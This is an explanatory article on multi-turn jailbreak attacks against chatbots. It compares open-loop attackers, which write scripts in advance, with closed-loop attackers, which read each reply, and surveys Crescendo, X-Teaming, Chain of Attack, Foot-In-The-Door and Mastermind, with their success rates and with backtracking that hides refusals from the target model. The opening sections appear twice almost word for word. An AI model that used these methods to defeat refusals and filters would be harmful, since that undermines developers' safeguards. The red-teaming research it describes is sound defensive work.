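# Open-loop and closed-loop adversarial prompts: attacking language models with and without feedback from their replies

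## Attacking a chatbot with or without reading its replies

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a language model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker types the text into the conversation as an ordinary user would. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants text in a web page or document that the model later processes.

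Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block what the training misses. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, which is one reason to automate the search.

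Red teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before somebody else does. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special case of behaviour elicitation, the search for inputs that trigger a chosen behaviour, harmful or not. A harmless example can therefore illustrate the whole subject. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how many moons Mars has. The chatbot correctly answers two, and the tester then tries to make it withdraw that answer. Huang and colleagues run a test of this kind, called self-affirmation, in which the target model fails if it says it made a mistake when its earlier answer was right.

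The tester could try this in a single message. A multi-turn attack instead spreads the effort over a conversation, so that the early messages build a context in which the final message looks reasonable. A program that writes such a conversation can either write each message after reading the previous reply (closed-loop) or write all the messages before sending any of them (open-loop).

### Attacker, target model and judge

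*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), describes three roles. The attacker writes the messages, and may be a person, a fixed template, a language model, an optimisation program or several models working together. The target model, which many papers call the victim, answers them. The judge decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Most of this research assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker sees the text of the replies but not the target model's internals.

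The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It can be a simple rule, such as counting a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. It can also be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model given marking instructions. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Crescendo succeeded on 98.5% of requests by the phrase list, 54.6% by the trained classifier and 48.5% by the general model. Most of that gap comes from replies that don't refuse but also don't provide what was requested.

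A common cause of such replies is intent drift, in which the conversation moves away from the original request and the target model answers something harmless. In the Mars case, the chatbot might respond to the tester's doubts by explaining how astronomers decide what counts as a moon. If the tester's program keeps asking follow-up questions about that, the conversation turns to captured asteroids without the chatbot refusing or withdrawing anything.

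Papers also differ on which reply the judge scores. Feng and colleagues score only the last one. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn within the limit, so an attacker can stop as soon as something works. They also separate the judge from the monitor, which is the safety system that a deployed chatbot runs. The judge measures the attack afterwards and may use information that no monitor has.

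### The two formulations

Write $q$ for the request, $m_t$ for the attacker's message number $t$, $r_t$ for the target model's reply to it, $s_t$ for the judge's score of that reply, and $T$ for the number of messages. In the formulation of Feng and colleagues, with the notation slightly simplified, a closed-loop attacker $A$ produces each message as

$$m_t \sim A(\,\cdot \mid q,\; m_1,\dots,m_{t-1},\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},\; s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

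The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since language models sample their output, and everything to the right of the bar is what the attacker knows when it writes. An open-loop attacker draws the whole sequence at once:

$$(m_1,\dots,m_T) \sim A(\,\cdot \mid q)$$

The target model $M$ behaves the same way in both cases:

$$r_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid m_1,\dots,m_t,\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

An open-loop attacker doesn't see the target model's replies or the scores, but it still uses its first two messages when writing its third. It can guess what the replies might be and write messages that make sense after most of them. The target model answers each message using the full conversation so far, so the same script sent twice can produce two different conversations. When $T=1$, the open-loop and closed-loop formulations are the same, because there are no replies to read before the first message.

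The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, a textbook chapter, sorts control systems by whether the controller uses a measurement of its output. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for an hour every morning, however warm the house is. Adding a thermostat closes the loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from a companion site to another control textbook, identifies robustness to uncertainty as the main benefit of feedback, but notes that feedback can also make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour. A thermostat next to a sunny window, for example, reads too warm and leaves the rest of the house cold. Intent drift is a fairly close parallel, with an evasive reply corresponding to the thermostat's bad reading.

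### Three places where feedback can enter

"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" describe how the attacker writes its messages within one conversation. But replies can also affect an attack between conversations, or long before it starts, and people often confuse these three cases.

Between attempts, the attacker can use a failure to decide whether and how to try again. *PAIR*, an older method, uses a language model to improve a single prompt. In the test of PAIR described in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), the attacker queried the target model up to five times and revised the prompt after each reply, while the target model saw none of the earlier attempts. Each conversation contained only one message, so the attacker used feedback only between conversations. Even the crudest form of retrying, which sends fresh scripts until one works, uses a little feedback, because somebody has to notice that an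 attempt worked.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) build this separation into software. One module writes messages, another chooses whether to advance, retry, restart or stop, and a third repairs failed messages. Of the five published attacks they rebuilt this way, three plan their messages before the conversation starts, then revise them when the replies are unfavorable. These are hybrid attacks, a category without a clear boundary. Zhang and colleagues group X-Teaming, an attack run by several cooperating models, with attacks that write messages adaptively, while Feng and colleagues describe it as planning first and revising later.

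The last place feedback can enter is training. A developer can run an attacker against a training target, score the replies and adjust the attacker towards whatever worked. In Feng and colleagues' method, the attacker writes a complete script, the training target answers it, and another model scores the last reply. Once trained, the attacker reads no replies. It is open-loop when it attacks, but it has learned from a great many replies in training, so it is quite different from a script that someone wrote from general knowledge. When a paper reports that an attack needs no feedback, it helps to check which of these points the claim covers.

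### "Offline" and "online"

Two of the most useful papers on this subject use "offline" and "online" for different distinctions. Zhang and colleagues call generation "offline" when the attacker plans its messages before the conversation and "online" when it adapts them to the replies, which matches the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop writing.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide methods by how they get information about the target model. The first family uses only prior knowledge and never queries the target. The "offline" family uses replies to messages other than the one it is now choosing. It includes models trained on records of old conversations and off-the-shelf models that read the target's earlier replies before writing the next message. Huang and colleagues count the second kind as offline because the attacker doesn't test candidates for the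 current message on the target and improve them based on the responses. The "online" family tests and improves candidates this way through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that succeed.

So an attacker that reads every reply can be online in one paper and offline in the other. Applying both sets of definitions to four simple designs gives:

| Attacker | Label under Zhang and colleagues | Family under Huang and colleagues |
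|---|---|---|
| Untrained for the task, writes a full script | offline | prior knowledge |
| Untrained for the task, reads each reply before writing | online | offline |
| Trained on the target model's replies to its own scripts, writes a full script | offline | online |
| Trained on the target model's replies to its own messages, reads each reply before writing | online | online |

Only the last row gets the same word twice. Feng and colleagues call their training "online reinforcement learning" and their attack open-loop, which is consistent but easy to misread. It is safer to use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" for how an attacker writes prompts, and to describe the training separately.

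### Why reading the replies cannot hurt an ideal attacker

An attacker that reads replies can ignore them, so any script is also a closed-loop strategy that sends the same next message whatever comes back. The best closed-loop strategy is therefore at least as good as the best script. Atanasov's robotics lecture *Markov Decision Processes* states this as a general fact about control and illustrates it with a two-game chess match that goes to sudden death if the score is level. The player can play boldly, which wins or loses with equal chance, or timidly, which always draws. A player who chooses the style for each game in advance wins the match at most half the time, while one who plays timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise wins it 62.5% of the time.

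If the outcome of each move were certain, the player could plan for it, and Atanasov notes that open-loop and closed-loop control then do equally well. Similarly, an attacker who could predict a chatbot's replies perfectly would gain nothing by reading them. In practice the replies vary, so reading them can in principle help.

Any case for open-loop attacks therefore has to assume a less than ideal attacker. One argument is that good closed-loop strategies are harder to find because there are more strategies to search. Atanasov counts the strategies for a small problem with 10 possible states, 10 possible actions and 4 steps. An open-loop strategy, or script, specifies one action per step, so there are $10^4$ scripts. A closed-loop strategy specifies a first action and then, for each of the three later steps, an action for every possible state, so there are $10 \times (10^{10})^3 = 10^{31}$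 strategies. Feng and colleagues make the same argument about conversations, where an open-loop attacker searches over messages alone and a closed-loop attacker searches over combinations of messages and replies. I take seriously the claim that closed-loop strategies are harder to find, but I put much less weight on the size of the gap.

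## Attacking a chatbot with or without reading its replies

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a language model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker types the text into the conversation as an ordinary user would. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants text in a web page or document that the model later processes.

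Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, but people still get past these safeguards. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The safeguards have improved in some areas, however. For biological misuse, the time experts took to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This added effort is one reason to automate the search.

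Red teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before somebody else does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, treat it as a special case of behaviour elicitation, the search for inputs that trigger some chosen behaviour, harmful or not. As a harmless example, suppose a tester asks a chatbot how many moons Mars has, gets the correct answer, two, and then tries to make the chatbot withdraw it. Huang and colleagues run a test of this kind, which they call self-affirmation, in which the target model fails if it admits to a mistake when its earlier answer was right.

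The tester could try this in a single message or in a multi-turn attack, where the early messages build up a context that makes the last one look reasonable. A program that carries out a multi-turn attack can write each message after reading the chatbot's previous reply (closed-loop) or write all the messages before sending any of them (open-loop).

### Attacker, target model and judge

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes three roles. The attacker writes the messages, and may be a person, a fixed template, a language model, an optimisation program or several models working together. The target model, which many papers call the victim, answers them. The judge decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues assume a black-box setting unless a method needs more access. In this setting, the attacker sees only the text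 of the replies, not the target model's internals.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. A judge can be a simple rule, such as counting any reply that contains no phrase from a list of refusals as a success. It can also be a trained classifier or a general language model with grading instructions. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied all three to Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, on a standard set of 520 harmful requests, Crescendo succeeded 98.5% of the time according to the phrase list, 54.6% according to the trained classifier and 48.5% according to the general model. The phrase list overcounts successes because many models write something harmless on the same topic instead of refusing outright.

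Such replies often come from intent drift, in which the conversation moves away from the original request and the target model ends up answering something harmless. In the Mars case, the chatbot might respond to the tester's doubts by explaining how astronomers decide what counts as a moon. If the tester's program keeps asking follow-up questions about that, the conversation ends up being about captured asteroids, and the chatbot has not refused or withdrawn anything.

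Papers also differ on which replies the judge scores. Feng and colleagues score only the last one. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score reaches a threshold at any turn within the limit, so an attacker can stop as soon as something works. They also separate the judge from the monitor, the safety system that a deployed chatbot runs. A judge can be given the original request, while a monitor may receive only one message at a time.

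### The two formulations

Write $q$ for the request, $m_t$ for the attacker's message number $t$, $r_t$ for the target model's reply to it, $s_t$ for the judge's score of that reply, and $T$ for the number of messages. In the formulation of Feng and colleagues, with the notation slightly changed, a closed-loop attacker $A$ produces each message as

$$m_t \sim A(\,\cdot \mid q,\; m_1,\dots,m_{t-1},\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},\; s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

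The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since language models sample their output, and everything to the right of the bar is what the attacker has to go on when it writes. An open-loop attacker draws the whole sequence at once:

$$(m_1,\dots,m_T) \sim A(\,\cdot \mid q)$$

The target model $M$ works the same way in both cases:

$$r_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid m_1,\dots,m_t,\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

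An open-loop attacker knows its own earlier messages when it writes the next one, but it doesn't see the replies or the scores. It can guess at the replies and write messages that make sense after most of them. The target model answers each message in the script based on the full conversation so far, so the same script sent twice can produce two different conversations. When $T=1$, the formulations coincide because there is no reply to read before the first message.

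The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, a textbook chapter, sorts control systems by whether the controller uses a measurement of the output it controls. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for an hour every morning, however warm the house is. Adding a thermostat closes the loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to another control textbook, lists robustness to uncertainty as a main benefit of feedback, but notes that feedback can also make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour. For example, a thermostat next to a sunny window reads too warm and leaves the rest of the house cold. Intent drift is a fairly close parallel, with an evasive reply as the bad reading.

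### Three places where feedback can enter

"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" describe how the attacker writes its messages within one conversation. But replies can also affect an attack between conversations, or long before it starts, and these three roles are easy to confuse.

Between attempts, the attacker can use a failure to decide whether and how to try again. PAIR, for example, uses a language model to improve a single prompt. In the tests in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), PAIR's attacker could query the target model up to five times and revise the prompt after each reply, while the target model saw none of the earlier attempts. Each conversation contained one message, so the attacker used feedback between conversations but not within them. Even the crudest form of retrying, which sends new scripts until one works, uses a little feedback because somebody has to notice that an attempt worked.

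Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) build this separation into software in *MT-JailBench*. One module writes messages, another decides whether to advance, retry, restart or stop, and a third repairs a message that failed. Three of the five published attacks they rebuilt this way plan their messages before the conversation starts, then revise when replies go badly. These three are hybrid attacks, but it isn't always clear which attacks count as hybrids. For example, Zhang and colleagues group X-Teaming, an attack run by several cooperating models, with attacks that write adaptively, while Feng and colleagues describe it as one that plans first and revises later.

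An attacker model can also get feedback during training. A developer can let it practise against a training target, score the replies and adjust the attacker towards whatever worked. Feng and colleagues train an attacker that writes a complete script, which the training target answers, and another model scores the last reply. The finished attacker reads no replies when it attacks, so it is open-loop in use, but it has learned from a great many replies during training, unlike someone who writes a script from general knowledge.

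### "Offline" and "online"

Two of the papers that compare these methods use "offline" and "online" for different distinctions. Zhang and colleagues call generation "offline" when the attacker plans its messages before the conversation and "online" when it adapts them to the replies, which matches open-loop and closed-loop writing.

Huang and colleagues divide methods into three families by how they learn about the target model. The first uses prior knowledge and never queries the target model. The second, "offline" family includes models trained on records of old conversations, as well as an off-the-shelf model that reads the target model's earlier replies and then writes the next message. They count the off-the-shelf model as offline because it gets no responses to candidates for the current message, and so cannot use them to improve those candidates. Methods in the third, "online" family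 try candidates on the target model and improve them through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs.

So an attacker that reads every reply can be online in one paper and offline in the other. Applying both sets of definitions to four simple designs gives:

| Attacker | Label under Zhang and colleagues | Family under Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model, writes a full script | offline | prior knowledge |
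| Off-the-shelf model, reads each reply before writing | online | offline |
| Trained on the target model's replies to its own scripts, writes a full script | offline | online |
| Trained on the target model's replies to its own messages, reads each reply before writing | online | online |

Only the last row gets the same word twice.

### Why reading the replies cannot hurt an ideal attacker

An attacker that reads replies can ignore them, so any script is also a closed-loop strategy, one that sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. The best closed-loop strategy is therefore at least as good as the best script. Atanasov, in the robotics lecture *Markov Decision Processes*, states this as a general fact about control and illustrates it with a two-game chess match that goes to sudden death if the score is level. In one version, the player wins or loses with equal chance when playing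 boldly and always draws when playing timidly. A player who fixes the style for both games in advance wins the match at most half the time, while one who plays timidly only when ahead wins it 62.5% of the time.

Closed-loop control has an advantage only when outcomes are uncertain. If the player knew the outcome of each move in advance, they could plan for it, and Atanasov notes that open-loop and closed-loop control then perform equally well. Similarly, reading a chatbot's replies would not help an attacker who could predict them perfectly.

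The case for open-loop attacks therefore depends on real attackers being less than ideal, or on the resources an attack takes. One argument is that good closed-loop strategies are harder to find. Atanasov counts the strategies for a small problem with 10 states, 10 actions and 4 steps. A script specifies one action per step, so there are $10^4$ scripts. A closed-loop strategy specifies a first action and then, for each of the three later steps, an action for every possible state, so there are $10 \times (10^{10})^3 = 10^{31}$ strategies. Feng and colleagues make the same argument about conversations, where an open-loop attacker searches over messages alone while a closed-loop attacker searches over combinations of messages and replies. The count probably exaggerates the difficulty for a language model, which can already carry on a conversation fairly well before any training as an attacker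 and doesn't work through strategies one by one.

An open-loop attacker can write hundreds of scripts in one batch without access to the target model. This doesn't reduce the target model's computation, since it still has to answer every message once the conversation starts.

An attacking language model can also drift, because it can't easily ignore a reply it has read, even when ignoring it would be best. Feng and colleagues argue that a mild deflection early in the conversation can steer the attacker's later messages toward harmless topics, and that conditioning on replies makes this worse. Defenders can also exploit the attacker's attention to replies, and *D-Judge* (2026) proposes defences that corrupt the feedback an attacker relies on. Neither point contradicts the argument about ideal attackers, since an ideal attacker would know how far to trust each reply.

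### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures here are invented. The tester in the Mars case has a three-message script. The first message asks how many moons Mars has, and the chatbot answers correctly. The second claims that a textbook gives a different number. Now one of two things happens: with probability 0.6 the chatbot hedges, allowing that sources might differ, and with probability 0.4 it stands firm. The third message takes up the hedge and asks the chatbot to withdraw its answer, since it isn't sure. After a hedge this works with probability 0.7. After a firm reply it works with probability 0.1, because it refers to a doubt that the chatbot never expressed. The script's overall chance is

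0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46.

A second tester reads the replies. After a hedge she sends the same third message. After a firm reply she sends a better one, which asks the chatbot to recheck a particular detail and works with probability 0.4. Her chance is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Now replace her with a program that reads replies but is prone to drift. When the chatbot hedges by mentioning how astronomers define a moon, the program sometimes asks about the definition and forgets the withdrawal. Its chance of success after a hedge falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the total becomes

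0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46,

the same as the script's. Reading gained 0.3 in the case that comes up 40% of the time and lost 0.2 in the case that comes up 60% of the time, and the two cancel. Which approach wins depends on how often the script meets a reply it wasn't written for, how much better a fresh message would do there, and how much damage reading does when the script was going well.

A hybrid attack tries to keep the gain and avoid the loss. It sends the scripted message after a hedge and writes a new one only after a firm reply, which in this example gets back to 0.58. Control engineers use a similar method, which Atanasov calls open-loop feedback control, where the controller computes a new script each time it observes a new state. He notes that this is guaranteed to beat a single fixed script and takes less computation than full closed-loop control.

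### Success rates over many requests, and on other models

Experiments run attacks on a whole set of requests and report an attack success rate. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If $s_{i,n}$ is 1 when attempt $n$ on request $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the set of requests, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,N})$$

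Extra attempts can matter as much as reading the replies. If every request were like the Mars case and attempts were independent, the script's success rate would rise from 46% with one attempt to 1 − 0.54² ≈ 71% with two, well above the careful tester's 58% with one. Real requests vary, and a second attempt helps less with the harder ones. Still, if a comparison gives one attacker more attempts than another, the difference in their success rates partly reflects the number of attempts.

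Studies also differ in what they count as one attempt. *Not All Turns Matter* allows each multi-turn attack one conversation of up to five messages, and configures the single-message methods to query the target model about as often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies use different requests, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, whether they reset the conversation between trials and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed task.

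Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against. Feng and colleagues measure it by sending the message sequences that succeeded against one model to another and reporting the share that succeed again. The rate excludes sequences that failed against the first model. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, and 9 of those 10 also succeed on the new model, the transfer rate is 90%, although only 9 of the original 100 requests have succeeded on the new model.

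An attacker that reads replies can be reused on a new chatbot either by resending its old messages or by running it again to write new ones. The results can differ greatly. Suppose the new chatbot hedges with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the other invented figures stay the same. The script's chance of success drops to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The drifting program, which reads the new chatbot's replies, has a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, although the two had tied on the first chatbot. If the new chatbot hedged more often than the first, the script would succeed more often than the program.

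## Crescendo and X-Teaming: attacks that read each reply

Crescendo is the usual starting point for closed-loop attacks on chatbots. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, first carried it out by hand in ordinary chat windows and then automated it. The attacker opens with a general question on a topic related to the harmful output they want. Each later message refers to something the target model has just written and asks for a little more, so the messages can stay mild while the replies move towards that output.

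In the Mars case, the program might begin by asking how astronomers discovered the planet's moons. If the chatbot mentions that telescopes can miss very small objects, the program can ask about those objects next. Later, it can ask the chatbot whether, given that explanation, it still says Mars has two moons. The program couldn't have written these follow-ups in advance, because they depend on the chatbot's remark about telescopes.

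### One turn of Crescendo

The program uses GPT-4 both to write the messages and to judge the replies. A turn goes like this:

1. The attacker reads the latest reply, along with a log of its own earlier messages, summaries of the replies and their scores. It writes the next message.
2. The target model answers.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target model refused or a content filter stepped in.
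4. After a refusal, the program deletes the message from the target model's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused. The attacker then writes a different message.
5. If there was no refusal, the main judge estimates how much of the request the reply fulfils, from 0 to 100, and whether it counts as a success. A checking judge reviews that verdict, and the result goes into the log.

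The checking judge handles cases where GPT-4 judged that a reply did what the request asked but did not count it as a success, because the content broke safety rules.

After step 4, which Russinovich and colleagues call backtracking, the attacker still knows which message failed and can avoid repeating it, but the target model sees no sign that it ever refused. This probably matters a lot, because the attack relies on models' tendency to follow patterns in recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. Backtracking requires either an interface that lets the user edit the conversation or direct access to the model through an API. When a chat window had no edit button, Russinovich and colleagues started over. A company running a chatbot can still log the deleted messages, so a monitor covering all of a user's traffic could count refusals that the target model no longer sees.

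Crescendo's default limits are ten rounds per conversation, ten rephrasings after refusals and ten independent conversations per request. In the published pseudocode, a refused message uses up one of the ten rounds. But Russinovich and colleagues also tested ten rounds with 20 rephrasings, a limit that could never be reached if refusals used up rounds. So the ceiling is either 10 or 20 messages per conversation, and 100 or 200 per request, depending on whether refusals count as rounds.

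How much backtracking helps depends on the request. Without it, one misinformation task still succeeded every time against GPT-4, but a hate-speech task rarely did. Allowing 20 rounds instead of 10 partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

Another experiment, on Meta's Llama-2 70B, tested why building on the replies helps. It used a three-message conversation that ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. Russinovich and colleagues estimated compliance from the first word of the reply, since this model tends to start refusals with "I" and agreement with "Sure". The last message succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but only 17.3% of the time when the first was left out. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring to the previous reply, success fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages.

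The messages in that experiment were fixed, so it is really evidence that scripts can build on replies too.

### Crescendo's results

The main comparison used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro as targets. One of the rival methods, the Contextual Interaction Attack, writes all its messages in a single call to a language model, so it is open-loop. PAIR, which improves a single message between attempts, was another. All three attacks in this table had ten attempts per request and the same judging criteria:

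| Attack | GPT-4, average per attempt | GPT-4, ASR@10 | Gemini Pro, average per attempt | Gemini Pro, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |

Crescendo clearly beats the script on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the gap on Gemini Pro shrinks from 40 points to 8, partly because neither attack can go above 100%. The two attacks also use different instructions, and Crescendo can replace refused messages within an attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading replies.

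Crescendo also reached 91% ASR@10 against GPT-4 on 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set. A test of 12 requests added GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2 70B as targets, and every request succeeded in at least 20% of attempts. When Russinovich and colleagues took messages that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to another, most requests still succeeded to some extent, but less often than with a fresh attack. Some of those messages referred to things only the first model had said.

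These figures depend on GPT-4's judgement, which also steers the attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later tested the public version of the program against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that had cut the success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Crescendo's measured success rate was 54.2%. The judge's verdicts didn't always match the researchers' own definition of success, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand as a check.

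### X-Teaming: an outline, a score and a rewrite

Crescendo's attacker has a goal but no route, and works out each step from wherever the last reply left it. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, add a route. Their system divides the work among four roles, each played by a prompted language model:

- The planner writes 50 outlines for each request. An outline gives the attacker a persona, a setting, a general approach and a list of phases leading from a neutral topic to the request. The system picks ten outlines at random.
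- The attacker writes the message for the current phase after reading the conversation and its scores.
- The verifier scores each reply from 1, a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 5, full compliance, and explains the score.
- The prompt optimiser rewrites messages that made things worse.

In the Mars case, an outline might have the attacker pose as a teacher checking a quiz. The outline's phases could cover how the class learned about moons, then disagreements between textbooks, and finally the chatbot's own answer. The outline fixes only the topics in advance, and the attacker writes the messages as it goes, so X-Teaming is closed-loop even though it plans.

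If a reply scores at least as high as the previous phase's, the attacker moves on. If the score drops, the optimiser uses TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the message using the verifier's explanation and then rewrites it. The "gradient" in TextGrad is this written criticism rather than a derivative, so the method needs no access to the target model's internals. The optimiser can try up to four times, after which the attacker continues from the best-scoring version.

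The planner runs again only if an outline ends with turns left and no reply has scored 5. It then adds phases and may change the approach, but it must keep the persona, the setting and the earlier phases.

One weakness of these rules is that they count an unchanged score as progress. If the Mars chatbot keeps giving pleasant, irrelevant answers that score 2, the attacker advances through the whole outline without a rewrite. The optimiser is much better at catching a sudden refusal than slow drift from the attacker's intent.

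Each conversation can last seven turns, and each rewrite uses one of them, so ten outlines allow at most 70 messages to the target model per request. Within this limit, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 85% against two sizes of Llama 3. The paper's abstract highlights a 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that test allowed 50 outlines of ten turns each, or up to 500 messages per request. With the same higher limit, X-Teaming succeeded on only 67.9% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

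Rahman and colleagues tested how much the optimiser adds, using a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training against multi-turn attacks. The attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests without rewrites, 92.7% with one, 97.6% with two, and 90.2% with three or four. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 requests, so the drop after two rewrites would be only three requests and may well be chance. The rise from the first rewrite would be nine requests, which is more convincing. The attack reads every reply even without rewrites, so the test measures only the benefit of repairing failed messages, not the full benefit of feedback.

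GPT-4o is the verifier, so its scores determine both when an attack stops and whether it counts as a success. Its verdicts agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter, 69% of the time. When an attack continues until one judge gives a reply the top score, the recorded successes will tend to include replies that the judge scored too high. With 70 replies per request, there are many chances for such an error.

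### Writing the messages first and repairing them later

Hybrid attacks plan more than X-Teaming does, because they start with written messages and not just a list of topics.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, start with a sequence of up to five messages that moves gradually towards the request. After each reply, a program measures how close the reply is in meaning to the request. Call this similarity $S_t$ for turn $t$. The program also sends the same message to the target model with no conversation before it, and measures that reply too, giving $S'_t$. It then chooses between three moves:

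- If $S_t > S_{t-1}$ and $S_t > S'_t$, the conversation is getting closer to the request and the earlier messages are helping, so it continues.
- If $S_t < S_{t-1}$ and $S'_t > S_{t-1}$, the message would have done better without the conversation, so it goes back a turn.
- Otherwise it stays on the same turn and rewrites the message.

Similarity is a crude guide to success, because a long explanation of how astronomers count moons is close in meaning to a request about the number of moons whether or not the chatbot withdraws its answer. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, therefore makes the final decision about success.

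The paper's most useful comparison here is between the planned sequence alone and the full attack with repairs. On one set of 50 requests, repairs raised success from 28% to 68% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 42% to 96% against Vicuna 13B and from 4% to 28% against Llama-2 7B. The same model wrote the messages in both versions, so this is a cleaner test than comparing Crescendo with someone else's script. However, the full attack could go through 20 iterations, so some of the gain comes from having more tries.

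In *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model first writes 12 messages of increasing severity. The name comes from a psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. When the target model refuses a message, the program deletes that message and checks the last reply that wasn't a refusal. If that reply fell short of what its message asked for, the program asks the target model to revise it. If the reply was adequate, the step up was probably too steep, so the program inserts a new message of intermediate severity.

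The attack succeeded on an average of 94% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench across seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones. It used 16 messages per request on average. Without the repairs, success fell from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B. So the planned messages accounted for most of the successes, although the version without repairs may still have dropped refused messages, which a pure script cannot do.

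ActorAttack is the closest of the three to a script. It comes from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), which now calls it ActorBreaker, and is named after actor-network theory, a sociological approach to how people and things influence one another. The attacker looks for people or things connected with the request and builds a chain of questions around them. According to *PLAGUE* (2025), it then plays both sides of the conversation and removes messages that would probably trigger a refusal. Crescendo uses the target's real replies instead.

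Papers differ on what ActorAttack does after that. *GRAF* (2025) describes it as refining messages that the target model rejects, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) as adjusting its path dynamically, while the Mastermind paper, discussed below, classes it as mostly predetermined. These accounts are compatible if ActorAttack changes little unless the target refuses. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested ActorAttack's components and found that trying more paths brought diminishing gains, while removing the chain of reasoning that connects the questions cut success sharply on every target model. The quality of the plan seems to matter more here than the number of paths tried.

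### Mastermind's case against both designs

In January 2026, Li, He and colleagues criticized both designs in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. They argue that systems that write one turn at a time, such as Crescendo, concentrate on answering the latest reply and drift into harmless side topics, while systems with fixed plans keep their direction but fail when the target model refuses or says something unexpected.

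In the Mastermind system, a planner writes a sequence of steps and the reply expected from each. An executor turns the current step into a message, and a controller compares the actual reply with the expected one. The controller can then move to the next step, send the message back for refinement with an explanation of what went wrong, or, after too many failed refinements, abandon the conversation so that the planner can start again.

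Mastermind also learns between conversations, without retraining any model. It first practises on Llama 3.3 70B with 200 separate requests, and a language model summarises whatever worked as general strategies that omit the details of the request. For a new request, the planner receives strategies that worked on similar ones. If the attack fails, the system swaps some strategies for others or combines two promising sets, then tries again.

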